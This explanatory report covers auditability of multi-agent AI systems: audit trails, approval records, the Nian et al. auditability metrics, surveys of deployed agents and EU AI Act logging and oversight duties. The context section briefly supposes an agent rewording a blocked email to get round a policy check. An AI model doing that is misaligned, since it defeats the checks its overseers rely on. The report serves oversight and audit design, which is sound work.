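# Making multi-agent AI systems auditable in production: approvals, audit trails, access to state and the choice of orchestration tools

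## Multi-agent systems, and what it means to audit one

A multi-agent system is software in which several AI agents divide a task and pass work or data to one another. Auditing one means working out afterwards, from its records, what the agents did, under whose authority, and whether they followed the rules. Making agents auditable is a separate engineering problem from getting them to work together, and solving the second does little to solve the first.

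### Agents, tool calls and state

An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which can only produce text on its own. To act, it writes a request in a fixed format, for example to look up an order. Ordinary software executes the request and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a 2025 engineering post from the company behind the Claude models, likewise defines agents as language models using tools in a loop. However, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, acknowledges that there is no consensus definition and that older kinds of software agent follow fixed rules.

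A tool call is a request by an agent to act outside the model, such as querying a database or sending a payment. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) include even harmless reads in their definition. They want software to check authority at every tool call instead of relying on a broad permission the agent received at the start, because the call turns a plan in text into an effect outside the model. Auditors care about tool calls for the same reason. An agent may plan a payment, drop the plan and return to it, but no money moves until it makes the call.

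State is everything the system holds that affects what it does next: task queues, memory, files, settings and pending approvals. Some of it exists because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The lead agent in Anthropic's 2025 research system saved its plan to memory at the start because the system would cut off its working text beyond 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the plan might be lost.

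The lead agent there was an orchestrator, the software or agent that assigns work to other agents and tracks its progress. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes one lead agent and 999 helpers that wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They used a common database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. In an earlier project on the same theorem, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state.

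Dividing the work lets each agent specialise and lets several run at once. IMDA adds that builders can set each agent's tools and permissions separately, whereas a single agent that does everything needs access to everything. This matters more for auditing than the other two benefits. Anthropic's documentation for its coding tool describes subagents that each have their own instructions, tools and permissions.

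Whether a team of agents also does better work depends on how its builders arrange it. On Anthropic's internal research test in 2025, a lead agent with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2%, though Anthropic also found that multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with a different arrangement. In its simulations, groups of users shared something, such as a budget or a food order, and in all four settings the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that the results differ because agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they interact as peers with no clear hierarchy.

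### A refund service

In an invented example with illustrative figures, an online shop uses four agents to handle refunds. An orchestrator receives each request and assigns the work. A records agent reads the shop's order database, a payments agent can issue refunds through the shop's card payment processor, and an email agent writes to customers. The service handles 2,000 requests a day with six tool calls per request, or 12,000 calls a day and more than four million a year.

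One morning a customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived cracked and asks for the money back.

1. The orchestrator opens the message in the support inbox, works out what the customer wants, and asks the records agent for the order.
2. The records agent queries the order database and finds one kettle, price $40, which arrived four days ago.
3. The records agent queries the customer's refund history, which is empty, and reports back. The orchestrator compares the facts with the shop's refund policy and tells the payments agent to refund $40.
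4. The payments agent queries the payment company to confirm that the customer paid for this order and has not already had the money back.
5. The payments agent orders the refund, and $40 leaves the shop's account.
6. The email agent sends the customer a confirmation.

These six calls include only those that reach another system, not the messages between agents. Each agent's permissions match its role. The records agent can read but cannot make payments, so an error there cannot move money directly, though it can still mislead the agent that makes payments.

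### From prototype to production

A capable developer could probably get a prototype of this running in an afternoon. The orders would be made up, the payment company's test mode would move no money, and the emails would go to the developer's own inbox. If the payments agent refunded $400 for the kettle, the developer would see it on the screen, rewrite an instruction and run the prototype again, and nobody would need any record beyond the screen and the developer's memory.

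In production, the $400 is gone. The shop may be able to ask for it back, but the customer has already received an email confirming that the money is theirs, and nobody can unsend it. The consequences now also fall on the customer, the finance staff whose accounts no longer balance, and perhaps a stranger whose address the email agent copied from the wrong file.

At 2,000 requests a day, a new one arrives every 43 seconds on average, and no developer is going to read them all. Rerunning a request is no longer safe either. If the service crashes just after the fifth call, a restart from the beginning could refund the kettle twice, unless the fourth call catches the first payment. Anthropic built its research agents to resume from where they had stopped, because restarting from scratch was expensive and annoyed users. The company also updates agents gradually, running old and new versions side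 by side, so that a change does not break work in progress. With this approach, two customers who write in the same minute may get different versions of the service, and anyone who examines a refund later has to know which version handled it.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient complains that the email disclosed information it should not have. The questions are then what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. For the refund service, the person asking for proof might be the customer's bank, the shop's accountant or a regulator. None of them watched the run, and they have no particular reason to take the developer's word for it.

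Anthropic's engineers concluded that the gap between prototype and production "is often wider than anticipated". They were writing about keeping long-running agents reliable. A refund service could run for a year without crashing and still leave no records for the accountant to check.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues separate three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and a system reaches it when an auditor can tell whether it followed the rules and, if it broke one, who or what was to blame. Auditability is a property of a system that produces, keeps and makes available enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to reach a verdict. Auditing is the process of examining that evidence to reconstruct what happened, check it against the rules and determine who was responsible.

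The distinction matters mainly because of timing. The accountant might audit the kettle refund in March, but whether it can be audited depends on what the service recorded in January, when the refund happened. If the service never stored the text of the refund policy that the orchestrator was working from, the accountant can't recover it in March. Nian and colleagues report some success in working out which agent wrote which part of a surviving text after the logs are gone, but they treat this as a fallback, and it can't establish whether anyone followed a policy.

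Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This nearly follows from the definitions, so it needs little experimental support. Even a service that has never paid a wrong refund is unauditable without evidence that its refunds were correct. A fully auditable service can still pay wrong refunds, but an auditor will be able to list every one.

### Traces and audit trails

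Most agent software already keeps some record of its runs, usually a trace, which lists the technical steps in a run and is made mainly for debugging. An audit trail is a protected record complete enough for someone else to establish what happened, under whose authority, and whether it followed the rules. The two overlap a good deal, and the same software may produce both, but a trace isn't necessarily an adequate audit trail. Builders tend to assume it is because they are normally the ones reading it, and they can fill any gaps from memory and have no motive to alter it. An auditor doesn't have the builder's memory of the system and has to allow for the possibility that someone altered the record.

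A trace of the kettle refund might contain the model's prompts, the name of each tool, how long each call took and a success code. That is enough to find out why the service was slow, but the trace may well omit who set the refund policy, whether a person approved the payment and which customer's data went into the email. Nian and colleagues make the same complaint about monitoring dashboards, which can display every prompt and tool name and still lack approvals, the caller's identity and any safeguard against tampering. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling*, identify another gap, specific to teams of agents. Existing methods may record messages, tool calls and task dependencies, but they do not link the remaining work, who is responsible for it and the evidence that justified each change. If the email agent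 fails and the customer never hears about the refund, a trace of the calls that did happen does not show that the customer was still owed an email.

Sometimes the omission is deliberate and reasonable. When users complained that Anthropic's research agents were missing obvious information, the engineers added tracing to find the cause. They also monitored broad patterns in the agents' decisions, but excluded the contents of individual conversations to protect privacy. Such patterns help to find common faults, but they could not show whether a particular email disclosed a particular address.

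By contrast, *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a system designed for auditing from the start. Subagents propose changes, and a supervising agent accepts or refuses each one and writes exactly one log entry per decision. The entry for an accepted change includes the resulting state and a proof that the system's rules still hold, and the entry for a refused change includes the rule it would have broken. Entries are kept in time order and never removed, so an outside auditor can review every decision. Debugging would rarely require that much detail on refusals, but it might matter a great deal to an auditor, because a refund accepted after two refusals deserves a closer look than one accepted on the first attempt.

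### Why several agents are harder to audit than one program

If the shop used an ordinary refund program, an auditor could read the code, see the rule that it applied to the kettle, and run the same request again on a copy of the same data to watch the same thing happen. Agents mostly rule this out. Anthropic found that its agents made different decisions from one run to the next even with identical prompts, and that small changes to the lead agent could alter the subagents' behaviour unpredictably. So a replay of the kettle request shows what the service might do, which is weak evidence of what it did in January. A single agent has this problem too. IMDA's point about teams is that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially when several such agents interact, and that tests of each agent alone will not predict how they behave together. (How far multi-agent systems bring risks that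 are different in kind, IMDA regards as still under study.)

Authority also passes through more people and software in a multi-agent system than in an ordinary program, where a user presses a button and the program does what the button is for. Surapani and colleagues observe that with agents, the one who asked, the one who chose the action, the software that holds the password and the service that receives the request may all be different. The customer asked for the kettle refund, the orchestrator decided on it, and the payments agent requested it from the payment company using the shop's credentials. All 2,000 daily requests look alike to the payment company because they all come from the shop. Only the shop can supply the delegation chain, the sequence of people and agents through which the authority passed, and only if its own systems kept it.

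Data follows the same route, and so do any errors in it. Suppose the customer had also bought a $90 toaster, and the records agent reported that order by mistake. The payments agent confirms that the customer paid $90 for the toaster and has not already been refunded, then refunds $90. The email agent confirms the $90 refund to the customer. Every call after the mistake is correct given what the agent received, and each agent's log looks clean on its own. To find where the error came in, an auditor needs to compare the customer's original message, the answer the records agent passed on and the contents of the order database at that moment.

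## The questions an audit must answer, and how far prototypes fall short

Disputes unlike the toaster error require different evidence, and a builder has to decide what to record before knowing which disputes will arise. Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an audit should deliver and work back to what the records must contain.

### Five questions and a verdict

They write the verdict as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

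An auditor has five questions to answer. The first two are what action was taken (s) and in what context (c). The third is whether the action followed a stated rule, and the answer, ν (the Greek letter nu), is either "comply" or "violate". The fourth is which person or component, or chain of them, was responsible (r). The fifth is how far to trust the evidence, which depends on σ (sigma), whatever protects the record against alteration.

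Context is the least obvious of these. Nian and colleagues illustrate it with their earlier example of a company agent that emails a customer. A policy check blocks the agent's first email, the agent changes the wording, and a person approves the second version. An auditor who sees only the final email can't tell whether the agent worked normally or found a way round the check.

To stay manageable, the framework covers only actions that matter to some rule, such as tool calls, database queries, approvals and handovers between agents, and leaves out the model's internal workings. For the same reason, it covers only "structural" rules, such as "This tool needs prior approval", which software can check from recorded fields. That excludes many of the rules people care about, such as "Do not disclose anything that could identify the customer".

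### Scoring a prototype's log

In a larger refund, again with invented details and figures, a customer wants $250 back for a coffee machine. The shop requires a finance manager to approve any refund over $200. The agents make their usual checks and the payments agent orders the refund, but the payment software rejects it because nobody has approved it. A manager approves the refund, the payments agent tries again, the payment goes through, and the email agent writes to the customer. This involves eleven relevant actions: seven tool calls (the usual six plus the rejected attempt), three handovers from the orchestrator to other agents, and one approval.

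The prototype's log is a text file. After each successful call, the developer's code adds a line with the time, the tool's name and a success code, so this refund leaves six lines. The table scores these lines on the seven measures Nian and colleagues use to decide whether a run is auditable.

| Question | Measure | Calculation | Prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Action coverage rate (ACR) | Relevant actions in the record ÷ all relevant actions | 6 ÷ 11 = 55% |
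| What happened? | Record fidelity (RF) | Average share of the necessary fields present, over the recorded actions | 3 ÷ 5 = 60% |
| In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage (LPC) | Phases visible in the record ÷ phases that occurred | 4 ÷ 6 = 67% |
| In what context? | Gap burden (GB) | Steps, or time, inside the invisible phases | 2 steps |
| Did it comply? | Structural policy decidability rate (SPDR) | Rules the record can settle ÷ all rules | 2 ÷ 5 = 40% |
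| Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness (AC) | Actions with a complete responsibility chain ÷ all relevant actions | 0 ÷ 11 = 0% |
| Can the evidence be trusted? | Integrity strength (IS) | Scale from 0 (no protection) to 3 (digitally signed) | 0 |

Record fidelity requires five fields: the time, the tool, whether the call succeeded, what the agent sent and what came back. The log lacks the last two. The six phases are the request, the checks, the refused payment, the approval, the successful payment and the email. The log contains no sign of the refusal or the approval.

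The shop has five rules. A manager must approve refunds over $200, no refund can exceed the price paid, the confirmation must go to the address on the order, a payment check must come before any refund, and an email must follow the refund. Times and tool names are enough to check the last two rules, but not the first three. On responsibility, the tool's name identifies the agent that acted, because only the payments agent can issue refunds, but nothing connects that agent to the orchestrator, the manager or the customer.

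Several of these scores look middling, which makes the log seem better than it is. The measures count every action equally, so the missing approval lowers the coverage score by only one-eleventh, even though an accountant would probably ask about it first. If nothing else were missing, coverage would be 91%. Nian and colleagues call a run auditable when all seven measures meet thresholds that the operator chooses, but they offer no guidance on choosing them. With a 90% coverage threshold, a log could omit the approval and still pass on that measure.

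The refused payment is missing from the log because the developer put the logging line where it runs only after a payment succeeds. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes ordinary logging as left to each piece of code, with no guarantee of completeness. It proposes making audit records "complete by construction". In the refund service, that would mean routing every tool call through a single component that writes the record whether or not the call succeeds. One such component, described by Nian and colleagues, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, so speed is a poor reason to leave it out.

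### One missing name

Suppose the developer fixes nearly everything. The new log records every call with its contents, every handover and every refusal. For the approval, it records a time and the word "approved", but not the name of the person who approved.

The rule requires a finance manager's approval, so to check a $250 refund the accountant needs to know the amount, whether someone approved it and who that was. Without the name, the accountant can't tell whether the refund complied with the rule or broke it, because the approver may have been a trainee or, in a badly built service, another agent. The answer is "undecidable", which Nian and colleagues write as ⊥ and treat as a third outcome beside "comply" and "violate".

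Their Proposition 1 generalises this. Write F for the set of fields that a rule π needs, and L for the audit record. If some field in F is absent from every entry in L that could bear on the rule, then π(L) = ⊥. This follows because an auditor must assemble all of F from the relevant entries taken together to decide the rule, and one missing field makes that impossible. They call this "not a deep result", but its practical effect is large. If one request in twenty leads to a refund over $200, the service pays 100 of them a day and 36,500 a year (illustrative figures again), and the accountant can't clear any of them, however many other entries the log holds.

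Taken literally, the proposition is slightly too strong. The kettle refund was $40, so it complied with the approval rule whether or not anyone approved it. A $250 refund with the entry "not approved" broke the rule. An auditor can reach both conclusions without the approver's name, though other cases under the rule can require it. The proposition holds if F means the fields needed for the case at hand.

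What counts as the record also matters. If the manager approved the refund in an office chat and the shop kept the chat, the accountant can get the manager's name from it, as long as something links the message to that particular refund.

The proposition means a builder should write the rules, then list the fields each one needs, before designing the log. A developer who starts from whatever the software emits will learn that a rule is undecidable only when somebody asks about it.

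### Are there exactly five conditions?

Nian and colleagues claim that these five conditions are all necessary and that a sixth would be redundant. They argue that the verdict has five parts, that each part needs its own kind of evidence, and that each kind can fail while the others hold. In their view, any other proposed condition either reduces to one of the five or limits how people may collect evidence.

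Much of this is true by construction. An auditor who also wanted to know why the orchestrator chose a refund over a replacement would need a six-part verdict. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log similar information, including reasoning traces that show which plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof of completeness and that future kinds of agent may need more conditions.

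The five also overlap more than the argument implies. Approvals are already on the list of relevant actions, so the single unrecorded approval in the coffee machine refund lowers action coverage, phase coverage and the share of decidable rules.

They reject timeliness as a candidate and place it under rule checking, as audit detection latency (ADL), the time from a violation until it can first be detected from the record. They class ADL as diagnostic, along with the average length of the recovered responsibility chains and the time needed to verify the record's integrity, so it isn't one of the seven measures used to decide whether a run is auditable. By their definition, a service can be auditable even if a payment to a stranger can't be detected from its records for two years. A shop that hopes to get the money back should also set a threshold for delay.

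Nian and colleagues are more convincing on privacy. They treat it as a constraint on the design of an audit, not as part of auditability, and the two do conflict, because storing the full text of every email makes the service easier to audit but exposes more of its customers' data. Calling privacy a constraint doesn't resolve the conflict, though. If the shop deletes addresses after 30 days, nobody can determine after that whether a confirmation went to the right one. The shop could check the address when it sends the email and keep only the result, but an auditor would then have to trust the check. Nian and colleagues mention redaction, encryption and hashed summaries (short fingerprints of the data) as possible solutions, but concede that they haven't established which of these keep enough evidence for an audit.

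Access is the best candidate for a sixth condition. The *Singapore Consensus* defines auditability partly by who can use the evidence, requiring that "authorised parties" be able to reconstruct and verify what the agent did. It also calls for interfaces through which end users can inspect actions taken on their behalf, and it makes whoever operates the orchestration layer responsible for keeping the trail coherent across organisations. The *Five-Plane Reference Architecture* assumes that an auditor may arrive long after the event with only partial access to the system's state.

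Nian and colleagues say that an auditable system must expose its evidence, but none of their measures tests whether an auditor can obtain it. L could be read as the record the auditor has in hand, in which case locked files would lower every score. But a service would then have a different score for each auditor, because the shop's accountant can open the order database and the customer's bank can't.

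The five questions are still useful as a checklist. Nian and colleagues propose that makers publish their answers on an "Auditability Card", along with an explanation of what happens when logs are missing. They have not yet scored a deployed system on all five questions and carried an audit through to a verdict.

### How large the gap is

One security scan suggests that real systems fall short. It used the scanner described in *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026), which reads agent code and settings without running them. The scanner applies 57 rules to find problems such as tools that pass unchecked text to dangerous commands, passwords left in files, and permissions wider than the job requires. On six well-known open-source agent projects, it produced 617 findings and rated 269 (44%) as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

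The scanner doesn't test whether anyone could reconstruct a run. Nian and colleagues argue that security is a prerequisite for auditability, because a system with unchecked tool inputs can't produce trustworthy records. This is true of some flaws, since an attacker who takes over an agent may also be able to rewrite its log. But a service could have such a flaw and still fully record the payment that an attacker extracted, or have no flaws and keep no records.

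The count is also uncertain. Of the 617 findings, 134 fell in the scanner's highest confidence tier. On a test set of 42 known flaws, the scanner found 40 and raised six false alarms. On OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, it produced 680 findings, of which automatic sorting marked 615 as likely false positives, mostly because they flagged privileges that OpenClaw's makers had granted on purpose. The six projects include research code such as MLAgentBench, a benchmark for machine-learning experiments, which has little reason to keep audit records. The scanner also comes from members of the same research group, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The scan is decent evidence that people who publish agent code neglect input checks, but weak evidence about their record-keeping.

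In *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, Yu (2026) searched the 200 source files of ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework, for the code behind each kind of control. ZeroClaw had no structured audit trail of agents' actions. It had a standard component for reporting events, but 68 files bypassed it and wrote their own log lines. Code that dealt with human approval appeared in 17 files, only one of them in the module meant for approvals. A developer who wanted to record the approver's name would have to find every place where an approval can happen, and could easily miss one. Yu searched for telltale patterns in a single project's code, so the study can't show how common the problem is.

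Commercial products are harder to examine. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public documentation for 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and contacted their developers. Ten of the agents gave users detailed traces of their actions, and another six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a limit. For many of the business products, the index couldn't establish whether customers could monitor individual runs. A product may keep good records that its maker doesn't advertise, and companies gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries. But a buyer who relies on the same documents to choose a product faces the same gaps in information.

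### How people build and supervise agents in practice

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest survey of agents in real use. Between April and November 2025, the researchers collected 306 survey responses, kept the 86 that described systems in production or pilot use, and interviewed the teams behind 20 more systems. Every survey question was optional, so the percentages are often based on far fewer than 86 answers.

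Their main finding is that people closely limit what agents do on their own. Of 60 systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% for fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the agents followed a workflow that people had laid out in advance. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) found similar caution in software development at 12 companies, which it rated on a scale from 0 to 5. In production, seven companies had reached level 1, where agents assist with code and documentation. Four were at level 2, where agents do bounded tasks such as code review, and one was at level 3.

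Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, using Claude to classify them. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest ones (87%).

The refund service's six calls fit within ten steps, but unlike most of these systems, it completes routine refunds without anyone looking at them. Two of the calls, the payment and the email, are hard or impossible to undo. When a person does check each result, their memory can substitute for a good log for a while, as the developer's memory does with a prototype. But it helps an auditor only if the system also records who checked and what they saw.

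Human checking is also the most common way to judge whether agents work well. Among 31 systems in the survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% relied on human checking and 52% used a model as a judge, with some using both. *AlphaEval* (2026) includes a survey, conducted in December 2025 and January 2026, of 27 AI product companies linked to a startup accelerator. Of these companies, 25.9% had no explicit criteria for evaluating their product, and 11.1% had structured test sets with automated evaluation.

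A company that hasn't defined a correct result in writing has probably written down few rules for an auditor to check. If a system has no rules, the framework of Nian and colleagues sets the share of decidable rules at 100% by convention, so a company can get full marks on compliance by never stating a policy.

Few builders seem to regard auditing as their most pressing problem. When Pan and colleagues asked for the top challenge, 38% of 29 respondents chose technical performance, which includes reliability. Another 17% chose compliance and user trust, and one person (3%) chose transparency and governance. The 3% figure somewhat understates interest in auditing, because the survey put version tracking "for auditability" under data and model integrity. But none of the study's thirteen headline findings concerns audit records.

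Teams that want good records will often have to build the record-keeping themselves. In 17 of the 20 interview cases, the team had written its own agent software instead of using an outside framework, and two teams had started with a framework such as CrewAI but dropped it for production. Among survey respondents, however, 61% used a framework. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks and events, and they warn against treating their figures as fixed rates for the whole industry.

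The numbers are also becoming outdated. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, so a survey today might well find longer runs between human checks.

Anthropic also reports that it can't reliably tell which of its customers' requests belong to the same run. The model supplier sees the individual calls but can't join them into a history of one refund, so the operator has to keep that history.

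## What laws and standards require of records and human oversight

Whether the law requires the operator to keep that history depends mainly on what the system decides and about whom, and little on the number of agents. An operator who uses the same four agents for two different jobs can have very different duties in each, so a builder should settle what the system is for before reading any rule about logs.

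### Start from the purpose

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies its main record-keeping requirements to "high-risk" systems. A system can be classed as high-risk on product-safety grounds, as with AI in robot-assisted surgery, or because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview includes software that sorts CVs and software that scores people for loans among its examples.

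Suppose the shop operates in the EU. Store refunds are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the refund service is not high-risk, even though it can wrongly refuse a customer $250. The Act classifies systems by type of use, regardless of the sum at stake.

Suppose the shop now lets customers pay in instalments and uses the same four agents to decide who may do so. The records agent collects the applicant's income and payment history, the orchestrator decides whether to lend, the payments agent sets up the instalments and the email agent sends the answer. Most of the code could stay the same, but the system is now high-risk because it assesses people's creditworthiness, even if the loan is only $40.

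The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) suggest that the rules cover all four of the shop's agents, even if only the orchestrator makes the decision. The law firm Arthur Cox reads the draft to mean that complex and agentic systems are assessed as a whole, by their intended purpose. Enzai, an AI governance company, quotes a passage covering agents whose linked actions "serve in conjunction an intended high-risk purpose". On that reading, a records agent that only fetches files is part of the high-risk system. The guidelines aren't binding, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. It would still be unwise to design a system that conflicts with them, because Addleshaw Goddard expects national regulators to follow them.

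Leaving the final decision to a manager probably wouldn't keep a system out of the high-risk category either. The European Commission gives the example of a scoring tool for housing and unemployment benefits, which is high-risk because it materially influences the decision. The law firm William Fry notes that fraud detection is excluded from the credit category, but not from the life and health insurance category. The Act also exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, unless they profile people, as credit scoring does. A provider that relies on this exemption has to write down its reasoning before launch, and regulators can ask to see it.

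### What to log, and how long to keep it

The Act divides the duties between a "provider", who develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, and a "deployer", who uses it. The definitions in *Article 12*, the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the legal text, cover systems that a company builds for its own use. A company that builds and uses its own credit agents is therefore both provider and deployer.

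The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer.

Article 12 lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification (face recognition, for example). Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. The article prescribes no fields for credit decisions. So a log that omits who approved a loan, the same flaw that made the coffee machine refund undecidable, does not clearly breach Article 12. A regulator could argue that it does, because the article requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". No court has settled the point, since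 the duty has not yet taken effect.

Article 12 also does not mention agents, handovers or protection against tampering. It refers to one "AI system", and the builder has to work out which events inside that system matter. If the records agent passes on the wrong income figure and the orchestrator refuses the loan, the handover surely matters, but no list in the Act includes it.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule that providers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* contains the same minimum for deployers. Other laws can override both articles, particularly data protection law, which in the EU forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. A shop would need a legal reason to delete all its credit logs after 30 days.

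Six months is also probably too short for this purpose. If a customer pays in 24 monthly instalments, the shop could delete the record of its decision a year and a half before the loan ended. Regulators may act even later. The EU's AI Office, which generally supervises an AI system when the same company makes both the system and its underlying model, has five years from an infringement to impose a fine.

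The words "under its control" matter when the agents come from several suppliers. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with the suppliers of its models, tools and services on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, makes breaches of this duty punishable by fines. But the duty does not cover tools, other than general-purpose AI models, that their makers publish under a free and open-source licence. A shop that builds its credit service on an open-source orchestration framework can't use Article 25 to demand missing log data from the framework's maintainers.

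### Human oversight is not the same as approval

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, override or reverse its decisions, and stop it. How far this goes depends on the risk, the context and how autonomously the system works. The Act doesn't require a person to approve each loan. Only remote biometric identification needs separate confirmation by two people, with exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

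An approval gate, where a loan waits until an authorised person accepts or rejects it, is one way to meet Article 14. Another might be to let small loans through automatically while a manager watches the results and can reverse them. The shop would have to justify its choice.

Article 14 requires the system to halt "in a safe state", so a stop button has to deal with unfinished work as well as running processes. This is harder to build for several agents than for one program. Suppose the manager presses the button after the payments agent has set up the instalments but before the email agent has written to the customer. All four agents stop, but the customer owes money under an agreement that nobody has told them about.

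Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to offer an organisational chart as proof. It prefers documentation that names the reviewer and sets out what that person may decide, what prompts them to step in and whom they escalate to, along with a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Deployers must also tell loan applicants that they are subject to a high-risk AI system. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the authorities.

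Article 14 names one weakness of human oversight, "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that awareness is hard to enforce in law. The objection seems right, because a manager who has 200 loans to approve before lunch may be aware of automation bias and still approve them all without checking them properly.

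### The dates, and the argument over the delay

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not change the text of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26. The term "Agentic AI" appears in the regulation only in a list of codes that describe which technologies an inspection body is qualified to assess.

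The regulation gives two main reasons for the delay: late technical standards and late appointment of national authorities. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and none on logging or oversight. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act.

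Members of the European Parliament voted 423 to 57 for the changes, with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act* (2026) press release. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported that banks were pleased. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they postpone the burden on high-risk systems without reducing it. She thinks the Act demands too much of these systems, and her complaint is not that borrowers have to wait longer for protection.

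Another argument against the delay is that a loan applicant turned down in 2026 by a system that keeps no logs may never find out why. Standards make it easier to prove compliance, but lenders can record who approved a loan without them.

The high-risk duties apply to a system already in service on the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. This test is hard to apply to agents, because their operators change prompts and models all the time. A shop that launched its credit service in November 2027 and wanted to rely on the exemption would need a good version history to show what had changed since.

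### Rules that already apply

Some duties already apply to the refund service. The Act requires providers and deployers of any AI system to take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate it, but not to guarantee a particular level. Since August 2026, companies have also had to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot. This probably covers the refund service, because it reads customers' messages and answers them by email.

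Older laws on business records require more, and they apply however the business does its work. The EU's VAT Directive of 2006 requires businesses to keep accounts detailed enough for tax authorities to check the tax. A refund normally reduces the VAT due on the sale, so the kettle refund belongs in those accounts whether a clerk or an agent paid it. Each member state sets how long a business must store its invoices. Records kept for VAT don't show which agent made a mistake, but they do need a lasting link between each refund and the original sale.

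Finance has stricter rules. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities, to keep many of their records for three or six years. Since a 2022 amendment, they may store electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or in a system with a time-stamped audit trail. That trail must show every change and deletion and, where applicable, the identity of the individual responsible, which is much more specific than what Article 12 requires. "Individual" fits a person better than an AI agent, so a broker-dealer whose AI agents edit its records has to decide whose name to enter.

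Under Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act, a bank or other financial institution subject to EU governance rules keeps its AI logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. A bank running the credit service should therefore check those rules before it decides to keep its logs for only six months.

### Guidance written for agents

The documents that deal with multi-agent systems directly are voluntary or not yet written. The US standards agency NIST maintains SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies have to use. Under one of its general controls, an audit record should establish, among other things, what happened, when, with what outcome and who or what was involved. NIST plans five "overlays" that would adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of AI system, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems.

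As of 20 October 2026, NIST had not published either of its planned overlays for AI agents, even as a draft. The page for its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* offered a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline, marked as a discussion draft, of the overlay for predictive AI. It listed the agent overlays only as proposed use cases, so a supplier that advertises compliance with the multi-agent overlay can be referring only to a proposal. (The project was called COSAiS until an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and it is now COSIS.)

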